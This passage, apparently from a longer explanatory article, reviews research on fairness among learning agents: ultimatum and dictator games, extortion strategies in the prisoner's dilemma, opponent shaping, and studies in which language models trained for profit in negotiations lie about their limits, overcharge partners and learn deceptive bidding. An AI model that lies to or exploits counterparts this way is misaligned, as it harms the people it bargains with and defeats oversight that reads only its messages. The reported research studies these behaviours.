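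The proposer in this version still gets zero when the responder refuses, but it uses the same row of its table after a refused low offer as after an accepted one. Each refusal therefore only slightly lowers a value that many successful low offers have raised. In the original version, the proposer has a separate row for a low offer that met a threshold of half, and there it can learn to offer more. This is probably why the change to the state matters so much.

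### Is the cause really inside the agents?

Earlier models explained fairness with influences such as reputation, empathy or population structure. Zheng and colleagues argue that none of these is needed, because maximising one's own accumulated reward is enough. Their claim is true in a narrow sense, since their agents have no reputations and get no reward for being fair, but the result depends on several choices the researchers made for the agents.

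One limitation of the Q-learning study is its small set of offers. A responder that is unhappy with 30 per cent can't ask for 35 or 40. The next option is exactly half, so the agents never have to find the even split among many alternatives. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the small number of actions and states, and an older model suggests that it could matter a lot. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) let players divide a pie of 40 units and offer any whole number from 1 to 40. Strategies that earned more than average became more common. Starting from an equal mix of all strategies, proposers ended up offering 9 units, or 22.5 per cent. When the researchers added random errors, the usual offer ended up between 1 and 9 units, depending on how error-prone each side was. The fair split was an equilibrium throughout, but none of these runs reached it. Their learning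 rule was not Q-learning, so this doesn't refute the newer result, but it is a good reason to repeat the Q-learning study with finer offers.

The agents also always face the same partner. Zheng and colleagues extended their study to 50 agents arranged in a line, each playing with its two nearest neighbours, and more than 80 per cent of choices were still fair. But each agent kept separate Q-tables for each neighbour, so the line was a chain of fixed pairs in which a proposer could still learn how a particular responder would react. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent meets a stranger every round and another agent benefits from its refusals.

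The 2026 review describes a different spatial version by Wu and co-authors, with agents on a two-dimensional grid. Each agent raises, lowers or keeps its current offer and threshold, rather than choosing from three fixed offers. Two settings control the size of these adjustments, and fairness increased when the settings were out of balance. Agents also ended up fairer when they used Q-learning than when they imitated others. This is better evidence that the effect doesn't depend on having just three options, but fairness still depended on the adjustment sizes, which is another sign that the designer's choices matter.

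The simulations also probably do not explain why people share. Zheng and colleagues consider their responders' behaviour consistent with experiments, but those responders refuse offers below 20 per cent about 80 per cent of the time, while people refuse them only about half the time. The simulated agents also needed tens of thousands of rounds just to stop making failed deals. The people in the four-country experiment were already asking for an even split in round one, even though they never expected to meet the same opponent again. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring habits from everyday bargaining, where power is usually more evenly divided. People may have formed those habits through repeated dealings, but they did so outside the game.

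The 2026 review, which shares several authors with the original study, repeats the claim that no outside cause is needed, but acknowledges that the approach still needs more direct testing against human behaviour and that other models of learning might reproduce the same patterns. The simulations do show that self-interested agents can learn to share evenly when they deal with the same partner for a long time and can see how that partner responds.

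### What happens without a veto?

The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the responder's right to refuse. The proposer's reward is then

r = 1 − p

whatever the other player does. Suppose a Q-learner with γ = 0.9 always proposes and can offer either nothing or half. Keeping everything earns 1 in every round, which is worth 10 in total. Giving half once and then keeping everything is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. The entry for keeping everything becomes the higher one in every state, so apart from occasional random exploration, the agent never gives anything away.

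No discount factor changes this. The reward from later rounds is the same whichever offer the agent makes now, so keeping everything always earns exactly 0.5 more. In the ultimatum game, a patient responder could make low offers unprofitable by refusing them. Here the other player has no action that lowers the proposer's reward, however patient it is.

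## When does a self-interested agent learn to extort its partner?

In the dictator game, one player takes everything because the other has no move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same moves and payoffs, but a selfish agent can still learn to force a very unequal result on its partner.

Suppose two merchants swap sealed sacks of rice every week. Each can send good rice (cooperate) or sweepings (defect), and neither can look inside the other's sack before the swap. Their points are as follows, with A's first:

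| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more points by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so two selfish merchants end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 if both had cooperated. These are the most common payoffs in the literature, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*. Other numbers create the same dilemma as long as the four payoffs keep the same order and two cooperators earn more than two players who take turns cheating each other.

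If the merchants swap only once, or know how many swaps there will be, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that cooperation becomes possible when they don't know which swap will be the last, because a merchant can then respond to defection by defecting in the next swap. The best-known strategy of this kind, tit-for-tat, cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move.

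Simple reinforcement learners rarely learn to extort their partners. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues note that agents which treat their opponents as a fixed part of the environment typically end up always defecting. These agents, called naive learners, improve their own reward without considering that others adapt to them or steer their learning.

### A strategy that fixes the split

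Game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could let one player dictate an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. Their "zero-determinant" strategies include a group that extorts, by enforcing this relation between the two players' average scores per round:

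own score − P = χ × (partner's score − P)

Here P is the payoff for mutual defection, 1 in the merchants' game, and χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 1 the scores are equal, and the strategy amounts to tit-for-tat, according to *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*. At χ = 3, the extorter gains three points above 1 for every point the partner gains above 1.

The extorter needs to remember only the previous round. For χ = 3, one version of the strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

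| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Some bookkeeping shows why the partner can't escape the relation. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of rounds that end in each of the four ways, in the order of the table. The extorter cooperates in a + b of the rounds. By the table, it also cooperates in 11a/13 + b/2 + 7c/26 of them. Over a long game these two figures must agree, which gives

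−4a − 13b + 7c = 0

The extorter's score above 1 is 2a − b + 4c, and the partner's is 2a + 4b − c. Subtracting three times the partner's score above 1 from the extorter's gives −4a − 13b + 7c. The extorter's behaviour keeps this combination at zero, however the partner changes the four shares.

If the partner always cooperates, b and d are zero and 4a = 7c, so both players cooperate in 7 of every 11 rounds and the extorter defects in the other 4. The partner averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extorter 41/11, or about 3.73. If the partner always defects, the two soon settle into mutual defection and get 1 each. A tit-for-tat partner also gets 1, because it always ends up level with its opponent and the relation allows equal scores only when both are 1.

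### Why the partner gives in

Under this relation, the partner scores 1 plus a third of whatever the extorter scores above 1. The partner can't raise its own score without raising the extorter's by three times as much, and it can't punish the extorter without hurting itself. It scores highest by cooperating fully. Press and Dyson conclude that the best response of an "evolutionary" player, one that adjusts its play towards a higher score, is to accede. A naive learner is such a player. Each small step towards cooperation raises its score a little, so training leads it to 1.91, even though mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

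Refusal worked as a threat in the ultimatum game because the proposer was learning too, whereas a fixed extorter learns nothing from it. According to Edge's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, Dyson described the winning strategy as "go to lunch" and added that only a new theory of mind could beat it. A partner would have to reason about whether the extorter might change its strategy. If it might, holding out makes some sense, since the extorter loses 2.73 points a round from mutual defection and the partner only 0.91. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation in this way.

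People seem to give in to extortion more readily when they know resistance is pointless. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extorting programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and the people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extorting programs earned a higher average payoff than they would have from mutual cooperation.

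Extortion works much less well against another extorter. If both players enforce the relation with χ = 3, each one's score above 1 must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both score exactly 1, so an extorter loses its advantage as extorters become common. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that recognising one another would help extorters only until their opponents evolved a way around it.

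### Learning to steer another learner

Press and Dyson worked out their strategy with algebra. A reinforcement-learning agent can find something similar by trial and error if its reward covers the whole course of its partner's learning. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and training typically goes like this:

1. The shaper and a naive learner play one episode, a game of many rounds.
2. The naive learner adjusts its policy to earn more in an episode like the one it has just played.
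3. They play again, and the shaper responds to the learner's new behaviour.
4. After many episodes, the shaper adjusts its own policy to raise its total reward over all of them.

The shaper's reward is still entirely selfish, but a policy that gives up points in an early episode can now score well if this makes the learner easier to exploit later. A naive learner doesn't account for this trade-off because it adjusts after each episode without considering the effect on later ones.

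Lu and colleagues trained a shaper in this way over 100 updates of its opponent. In their version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 against each other. Against the shaper, the naive learner averaged −2.14 and the shaper −0.51. The shaper played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative. It then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, and the learner was always a few updates behind.

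That lag explains how a learner could score below −2, which a pure extortion strategy can't achieve because constant defection guarantees at least −2. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with one that worked out its best reply before every episode, the shaper could no longer benefit from the lag. It averaged −0.71 with a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy, which nobody had programmed into it. However, in these small games the shaper had the unusual advantage of being able to read its opponent's policy directly.

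Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) removed that advantage in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Their agent, SHAPER, sees only the play itself, but its memory carries over from one episode to the next. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where two naive learners got −2.0 each, SHAPER averaged −0.1 and its opponent −2.8. In another test, the opponent stopped learning after two episodes. SHAPER responded by defecting, even when the opponent was fully cooperative. Its earlier cooperation evidently served to influence the opponent's learning, and it ended once that learning stopped.

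Shaping can also help the naive partner. Khan and colleagues tested a version of the dilemma in which agents move around a grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact. The mix of coins an agent holds determines how likely it is to cooperate. Two naive learners got 5.56 each per episode, while SHAPER got 22.44 and its naive partner got 21.49. SHAPER picked up most of the coins early on, especially the defect coins, so its partner had mainly cooperate coins to practise with and learned to prefer them. Two older shaping methods also raised both scores, but with them the naive partner scored higher than the shaper.

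*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of result with a different training method. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents learned to extort naive learners even when they started out defecting all the time. A trained agent first coaxed its partner into cooperating, then exploited it towards the end of the run. In a second game, two agents eat apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. The naive partner did more than its share of the cleaning but still earned more than it did alongside agents trained by other methods. This may be a case of mutually beneficial exploitation.

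### The same experiment with language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether language models could do this too. They took two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and trained both further with reinforcement learning. Each copy answered every round with a single token, such as "C" or "D". The naive copy saw the rules and the last round, and updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of all outcomes, and updated only after five episodes.

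The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma were 4 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for the victim. They also used three other games and a modified dilemma:

- In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they differ.
- In chicken, going straight while the other player swerves earns 3 and swerving earns 1. Both get 2 if they both swerve, and −5 if neither does.
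- In the stag hunt, two players who hunt the stag together get 4 each. Hunting a hare is safer but pays less.
- In the modified dilemma, the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation.

These were the average rewards per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
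| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The scores in the prisoner's dilemma imply that the opponent cooperated almost every time while the shaper defected in about 97 per cent of rounds. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. Opponents that started out less cooperative needed longer encouragement, but the shaper still ended up scoring at least 3.95 against them.

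This goes beyond extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. An extorter must leave its partner with at least 1, which with these payoffs limits its own score to about 3.67. An opponent scoring 0.10 could do better by defecting every round, which guarantees at least 1. It probably didn't learn this because by then it almost never tried defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the scores over 100 games after training, so their figures don't show how long such a lopsided result would last if the opponent kept learning and occasionally experimented.

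They also checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. When they gave one of two naive learners a running count of the outcomes in each episode, both still scored 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information was not enough without a reward that spanned the opponent's updates.

In the stag hunt, the shaper's reward was as selfish as before, yet its partner's score still tripled. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners had settled for hares because neither learner could rely on the other, so the shaper could earn the higher reward for stag only by teaching its partner to hunt it too. In the modified dilemma, by contrast, the cooperative result came after the researchers changed the shaper's reward. They also considered rewarding it with the sum of both players' points, but that shifted the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects.

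These results all come from one small model choosing between two moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, or models that can talk before they act, might behave differently. Their main experiments always pair a shaper with a naive learner, so the results don't show what happens when both agents can shape.

### When the partner can shape too

Meulemans and colleagues took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other, and both became cooperative. Each agent's extortion made cooperation the more rewarding response for the other, so training pushed both toward cooperation. Lu and colleagues found a similar result. After training with copies of itself, their shaper averaged −1.01, almost exactly the score for mutual cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat.

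These agents had the same selfish reward as the ones that exploited naive learners, but their partners were different. A naive learner adapts blindly to whatever the shaper currently makes worthwhile, so the shaper gains by extorting it. A partner that has learned to shape makes its cooperation depend on the other agent's behavior, so extorting it loses more reward later than it gains now.

An agent that can retaliate must still learn that retaliation works. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a group of only learning-aware agents from scratch, the group never escaped mutual defection. No agent could observe another learning within a run, so their rewards gave no evidence that cooperating now might make a partner more cooperative later. Adding naive learners to the group solved the problem. The agents learned to switch from constant defection to extortion by playing against the naive learners,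 then from extortion to cooperation by playing against each other. Lu and colleagues used a similar sequence, training their shaper against naive learners at first and gradually replacing them with copies of the shaper.

An agent can become a shaper, or a victim of one, without a special training method. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen strategies. The agents weren't told which kind they faced, so they learned to work it out during the game and adapt, which made them exploitable. When the researchers froze an agent that had learned to adapt to the simple opponents and trained a new one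 against it, the new agent learned extortion. When two of these extorters trained together, they moved towards cooperation.

Weis and colleagues also trained agents against both kinds of opponent from the start, and these agents ended up cooperating with each other. But cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when the researchers removed the simple opponents or told each agent who its opponent was. In both cases the agents no longer had to adapt during a game, so they could not influence each other within it.

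One agent can exploit another even when both account for each other's learning. An older method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), looks ahead to its opponent's next update and assumes that the opponent is naive. Lu and colleagues' shaper, which plans over 100 updates, averaged −0.73 against LOLA, which averaged −2.09. They got this result when they trained the shaper with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best performers, but training it with a policy-gradient method led to near-equal scores of −1.03 and −1.02. The ability to shape a partner therefore gives an agent some protection against extortion, but a more far-sighted opponent may still extort it.

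When two agents pressure each other, the result can also be disaster rather than cooperation. Lu and colleagues tested LOLA in a version of chicken where each player loses 100 points in a crash. A LOLA agent tends to go straight early on to teach its opponent to swerve, and this works against most learners. When two LOLA agents played each other, both went straight and averaged −85.96 points each, although either would have lost at most one point by swerving.

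## What happens when language models are trained to win negotiations?

The language models that learned to exploit a partner in the prisoner's dilemma chose between two moves and couldn't talk. A model that bargains over a price also chooses its words, so it can mislead the other side as well as make demands. Miceli-Barone and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh studied both behaviours, first in untrained models and then in models they had trained on profit alone.

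The buyers and sellers haggled over ten cheap goods such as rice, salt and soap. In each round, both sides sent a price and a short message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint, so a bid of $1.80 and an asking price of $1.60 would produce a deal at $1.70. If they had no deal after six rounds, both got nothing. The researchers always set the buyer's reservation price above the seller's, so some price would always benefit both sides.

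They also varied what each side knew:

- Full information: both sides know both reservation prices.
- Buyer unaware: the seller knows both prices, while the buyer knows its own price and the range that contains the seller's.
- Seller unaware: the buyer knows both prices, while the seller knows its own price and the range that contains the buyer's.
- Both unaware: each side knows its own price and the range that contains the other's.

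Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated the conversations with access to both sides' true reservation prices. On the honesty scale, an outright lie scores 0, being open about one's limit while still pursuing one's own interest scores 3, and helping the other side at one's own expense scores 4. On the credulity scale, an agent scores 0 if it ignores or questions everything the other side claims, 2 if it weighs those claims critically, and 4 if it trusts the other side even against its own interest.

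### Untrained models mislead without profiting

Each of five untrained models bargained with a copy of itself in 320 trials. They reached a deal at least 97.5 per cent of the time in every condition. Informed buyers were about as misleading as informed sellers, with average honesty scores between 1.01 and 1.26. The uninformed side was slightly too trusting, with average credulity between 2.25 and 2.69.

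Informed buyers and informed sellers both got less than half of the surplus, although game theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. Uninformed sellers took 62 to 68 per cent when facing informed buyers, apparently because the sellers opened with very high prices and the buyers conceded from there.

Some lies accompanied good deals. One seller, played by Claude Opus 4.7, could profitably sell a loaf of bread for anything above $1.32. It claimed it couldn't go below $2.30 and sold the loaf at that price, which gave it 74 per cent of the surplus.

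Comparing the five models can't show whether dishonesty helps a model gain more, because each model bargained with itself. One copy's gain from a better price is the other's loss, so a model's average gain over both roles is always close to half the surplus. Claude Opus 4.7, the least honest model, had almost the same average gain as the others. Training one side while leaving the other unchanged is a better test.

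### How GRPO trains a bargainer

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task. The reward was the trained side's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. A training step works like this:

1. The model negotiates the same sale several times, with the same product and reservation prices. Its choice of words is partly random, so the conversations differ. The Edinburgh team used 64 sales per step and 16 attempts at each.
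2. The training program calculates the reward for each attempt.
3. It compares each reward with the rest of the group. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes the text that the model wrote in above-average attempts more probable, and the text in below-average attempts less probable.
5. The updated model negotiates a new batch of sales.

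The Edinburgh team replaced each reward with its rank in the group before calculating the advantage, so that one extreme result couldn't dominate. Suppose a rice seller with a reservation price of $1.00 makes four attempts to sell to a buyer with a reservation price of $2.00:

| Result | Reward | Advantage from rewards | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $1.40 | 0.40 | −0.23 | −0.45 |
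| Sale at $1.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sale at $1.90 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| No deal | 0 | −1.45 | −1.34 |

The update in step 4 applies to everything the model wrote during an attempt. If the seller lied about its costs before making the $1.90 sale, the update makes both the lie and the price more likely, even if the buyer ignored the lie.

Like the Q-learning seller's reward, this one doesn't count the buyer's gain. A seller that gets half the surplus in every sale can raise its average reward by demanding 90 per cent, as long as more than 56 per cent of buyers still agree. Each buyer whose deal fails loses its share of the surplus. The reward also keeps rising as the price goes above the buyer's reservation price.

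To keep training stable, GRPO's training objective offers no further gain once an update has changed the probability of a piece of text by about 20 per cent. The researchers repeated their experiments with a related method, CISPO, which replaces this limit with a looser cap. With both methods, they added a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

### Training raises profits and lowers honesty

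The researchers trained the buyer against an unchanged seller, with only the buyer knowing both reservation prices. They then trained the seller with the roles reversed. They ran the trained and untrained versions on the same sales, with about 320 trials per condition. The table shows the change in price, as a fraction of the surplus, and the change in the trained side's honesty score.

| Trained side | Method | Change in price | Change in honesty |
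|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

For a bag of rice with a surplus of $1.00, the trained buyer would pay about 45 cents less. Only the seller trained with CISPO had an average price above the buyer's reservation price, and the buyer's average gain fell from 0.63 of the surplus to −0.03.

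This more aggressive seller also made fewer sales. Its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the seller trained with GRPO. Although it charged buyers more when it did sell, the lost sales meant that its average gain rose by only 0.18 of the surplus, compared with 0.31 for the GRPO seller.

The untrained buyer contributed to its own losses by sometimes bidding above its reservation price. It could not have lost money otherwise, because the price can never be higher than the buyer's bid. The seller learned to ask for prices that took advantage of this mistake. A simple program that blocked such bids would have prevented the losses, although the seller could still have taken nearly all of the surplus.

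### Why the harm was in the offers

Training barely changed the models' messages. In one example, a seller and a buyer negotiated over a 5 kg bag of salt. The seller's reservation price, the lowest it should accept, was $4.52, and the buyer's, the highest it should pay, was $6.17. Two untrained models opened with vague remarks about a fair price. The buyer then bid its full $6.17, the seller asked for $5.50, and they traded at about $5.84. After CISPO training in both roles, the opening messages were almost the same, and the seller still wrote that it wanted a price "that benefits both parties". But it asked for $7.00, and the deal closed in the next round at $6.50, which was 33 cents above the buyer's reservation price and left the buyer with a loss.

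This is probably because an offer affects the reward more directly than a message does. If a seller asks for 40 cents more and the buyer's bid is still high enough, the price rises by 20 cents. A message changes the price only if it changes what the other side offers. Changing a few digits also keeps the text close to the original model's, so the penalty for drifting from that model has little effect.

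Tougher offers seem to explain most of the seller's gain and much of the buyer's, because both gains persisted under full information. A false claim about costs shouldn't fool a buyer that already knows them, yet the GRPO seller raised its price by 0.37 of the surplus when the buyer knew both reservation prices and by 0.35 when it didn't. The GRPO buyer lowered the price by 0.31 with full information and by 0.45 when the seller was uninformed.

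The fall in honesty is harder to interpret. The judge gave the trained salt seller an honesty score of 0, the score for an outright lie, although its opening message made no factual claim about its costs. The paper prints only the opening messages for this sale, so the seller may have lied later. Or the judge may have considered it dishonest to promise fairness while proposing a harsh price. When the researchers trained only the buyer, the untrained seller's honesty score fell by about 0.1 in some conditions, so each agent's rating may partly reflect the whole conversation.

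However, aggressive prices alone don't explain the lower honesty scores. In a test without ranked rewards, the GRPO buyer's honesty score fell by 0.30 and the CISPO buyer's by 0.18, even though the GRPO buyer lowered the price by slightly less (0.37 versus 0.40). Training probably made the models more misleading, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Someone who monitored only the messages would miss most of the harm, because detecting it also requires comparing the prices with each side's limit.

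### Self-play does not lead to an even split

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model against itself as both buyer and seller. In any completed deal, a price change benefits one side by exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the reward doesn't favour an even split. The model became a tougher bargainer in both roles, but the effect was two to three times larger when it was selling. When two trained copies bargained with each other, prices usually moved in the seller's favour, by up to 0.23 of the surplus. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO.

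Joint training also reduced total welfare, the sum of the two sides' shares of the surplus. This sum is 1 with a deal and 0 without one, so average welfare equals the deal rate. The paper reports a loss of up to 0.14, or 14 fewer deals per 100 attempts. Its main text attributes this figure to self-play, but the appendix gives it for the jointly trained model selling to an untrained buyer. In that pairing, the buyer's share fell by 0.27 and the seller's rose by only 0.13. For two trained copies, the appendix reports a loss of 0.08.

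These results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The same model was the victim in the one-sided experiments, and a more capable buyer might not bid above its own limit. The agents had no memory of earlier deals, so an overcharged buyer couldn't refuse to buy from the same seller again. With repeated sales, a reward for long-term profit might have favoured lower prices. All the honesty scores came from GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five untrained models it judged. Still, both training methods moved the price and the trained side's honesty in the same direction, whether the model was buying or selling.

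### When capturing the surplus counts as success

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, to buy Amazon products from an untrained copy of itself. They used GRPO with 802 products and kept another 128 for testing. The buyer's reward was again its share of the surplus, with zero for no deal and −1 for bidding above its budget or breaking the required message format. Software blocked the seller from agreeing to a price below its cost, so unlike the Edinburgh buyers, these sellers couldn't lose money on a deal.

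The buyer's tactics changed in four stages:

- Steps 0 to 12: the buyer stopped opening near its budget and began making very low offers.
- Steps 12 to 20: its offers became so low that sellers kept refusing, and the deal rate reached its lowest point.
- Steps 20 to 30: it opened slightly higher and reached more deals.
- Steps 30 to 60: it lowered its opening offers again but kept sellers talking for longer, and it still closed about 90 per cent of possible deals.

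On the test products, training raised the deal rate from 73.4 to 92.0 per cent and the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals from 0.24 to 0.84. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, had a similar deal rate of 91.8 per cent but took only 0.44 of the surplus.

More deals mean more total welfare, so this training didn't cause the kind of loss seen in the Edinburgh study. But Liu and colleagues don't report what happened to the sellers. A rough calculation from the deal rates and shares suggests the seller's average gain per negotiation fell from about 0.56 of the available surplus to 0.15, which means the buyer took all of the extra value and most of what the seller used to get.

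In the paper's main example, a buyer with a budget of $56 negotiated for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then truthfully said that $56 was its maximum and paid it, gaining nothing. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30 with the message "I can go no higher." The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79 per cent of the surplus. The trained buyer's claim would be an outright lie on the Edinburgh honesty scale, but Liu and colleagues call it persuasion and don't measure honesty. The untrained seller wasn't honest either, claiming that it couldn't go below $30.

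Liu and colleagues also tested the buyer against sellers instructed to sound sad and desperate. The trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. They treat this as robustness and criticise other models for "artificial empathy". The instruction changed how these sellers talked but not what the products cost them, though indifference to desperation could be a serious fault if the sellers were really in need. The trained buyer also earned slightly less from these sellers than from ordinary ones, so the test doesn't show that it took extra advantage of desperation.

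In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used CISPO to train Qwen3-30B as a seller with three products and three possible buyers. Each buyer could buy one product, and the seller could send seven messages in total. The buyers were frozen copies of the trained buyer from the Amazon study. The reward was the seller's profit as a fraction of what it would make by selling everything at list price. Charging more than the list price added nothing to the reward, and breaking a rule, such as offering to sell below cost, gave a reward of −1.

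The untrained seller broke a rule in 43.3 per cent of its negotiations. This rate fell sharply in the first 15 steps of training and ended at 1.3 per cent. The deal rate fell until about step 20, as the seller learned to reject low offers, then recovered as it made better counter-offers. These were the results on new products:

| Seller | Items sold | Share of list-price profit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 66.2% | 0.18 |
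| Trained Qwen3-30B | 64.7% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 0.32 |

In *Learning to Sell*, Liu and colleagues call the general models' extra deals a weakness because they came with lower profits. Those deals may have been good for buyers, but none of the paper's six measures covers buyers' gains or the seller's honesty.

Some of the trained seller's profit came from better matching. It sold 68.7 per cent of its items to the buyer who valued them most, up from 54.4 per cent, which can increase the total surplus. It could also bargain hard without lying. In one example, it correctly told a buyer that an offer of $40 for a video recorder was below its cost of $42.07. It then sold the same buyer another recorder for $140. That recorder cost the seller $55.99 and was worth $147.60 to the buyer, so the buyer kept about 8 per cent of the surplus.

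### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also become more deceptive without any change to the model itself. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile that listed its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' claims, and the auditor, who compared those claims with the profiles. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

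Even before the rewrite, agents with no instructions about deception made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions. Afterwards, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10 per cent to 20–48 per cent, and they deceived more often. GPT-5, for example, made deceptive claims in 78 per cent of its turns, up from 64 per cent. In the paper's illustration, an agent too limited to win any bids starts winning after it changes its claims but not its abilities, so the client would end up with a worse supplier.

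Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an "evolutionarily stable" strategy, but a single rewrite can't show whether a strategy would last. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of extra lies from the effect of a better sales pitch.

The researchers also told some agents to favour truthful strategies when rewriting their instructions. With this guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid. Gemini and another model, Kimi-K2, deceived in a smaller share of turns (about 40 per cent) than agents without the guidance, but made more false claims per session (5.3 to 5.4, compared with about 3.7). Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as more intense rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of distinct deceptive claims. These agents' success is therefore weak evidence that honest bidding wins.

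When the researchers tested the new strategies in nine other scenarios, Gemini and Qwen3-Max won every bid with instructions that favoured deception. Qwen3-Max won 67 per cent of bids with instructions that favoured honesty, still far more than the 11 to 22 per cent won by agents that hadn't rewritten their instructions.

None of these four studies rewarded a model for telling the truth or for the other side's gain. Even the agents told to favour honesty were trying to win. A reward equal to the total surplus would discourage failed deals but not unequal ones. A reward equal to the product of the two sides' shares would favour an even split, as in the Nash bargaining solution, but a model could still lie to reach it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recommend changing the reward, having a third party enforce honesty, or training directly against deception before anyone deploys such negotiators,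 but they tested none of these.

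## When does maximising total reward sacrifice fairness?

A designer who wants an agent to consider everyone it affects can reward it for their combined gains, but this gives the agent no reason to share its help evenly. Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two customers, a bakery that gains 3 from each hour and a florist that gains 1. If the bakery gets h hours, it gains 3h and the florist gains 10 − h. The total is 10 + 2h, which is highest when the bakery gets all 10 hours and the florist gets none.

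A welfare function turns the utilities of several parties into one number for the agent to maximise. The sum is the simplest, and other functions divide the hours differently:

| Welfare function | Hours for the bakery | Bakery's gain | Florist's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| α-fairness, α = 0.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Nash product | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| α-fairness, α = 2 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 17.3 |
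| Worst-off party's gain | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

The Nash product multiplies the two gains, which gives 3h(10 − h) and peaks at five hours each. Maximising it gives everyone some gain whenever possible, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Maximising the worst-off party's gain moves hours to the florist until both gain 7.5. The price of fairness is the share of the highest possible total that is lost by choosing a fairer split. Here it is a third for the Nash product and half for maximising the worst-off party's gain.

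The α-fair functions cover the range between these choices with one setting, which has nothing to do with the learning rate α:

W = Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α)

At α = 0, this formula is the sum of the gains. At α = 1, it would divide by zero, so it is replaced by the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which leads to the same choice as the Nash product. As α grows, the result approaches that of the worst-off rule. At the best division, moving a minute from the florist to the bakery adds as much welfare as it removes, which in this example happens when the bakery's gain is 3^(1/α) times the florist's.

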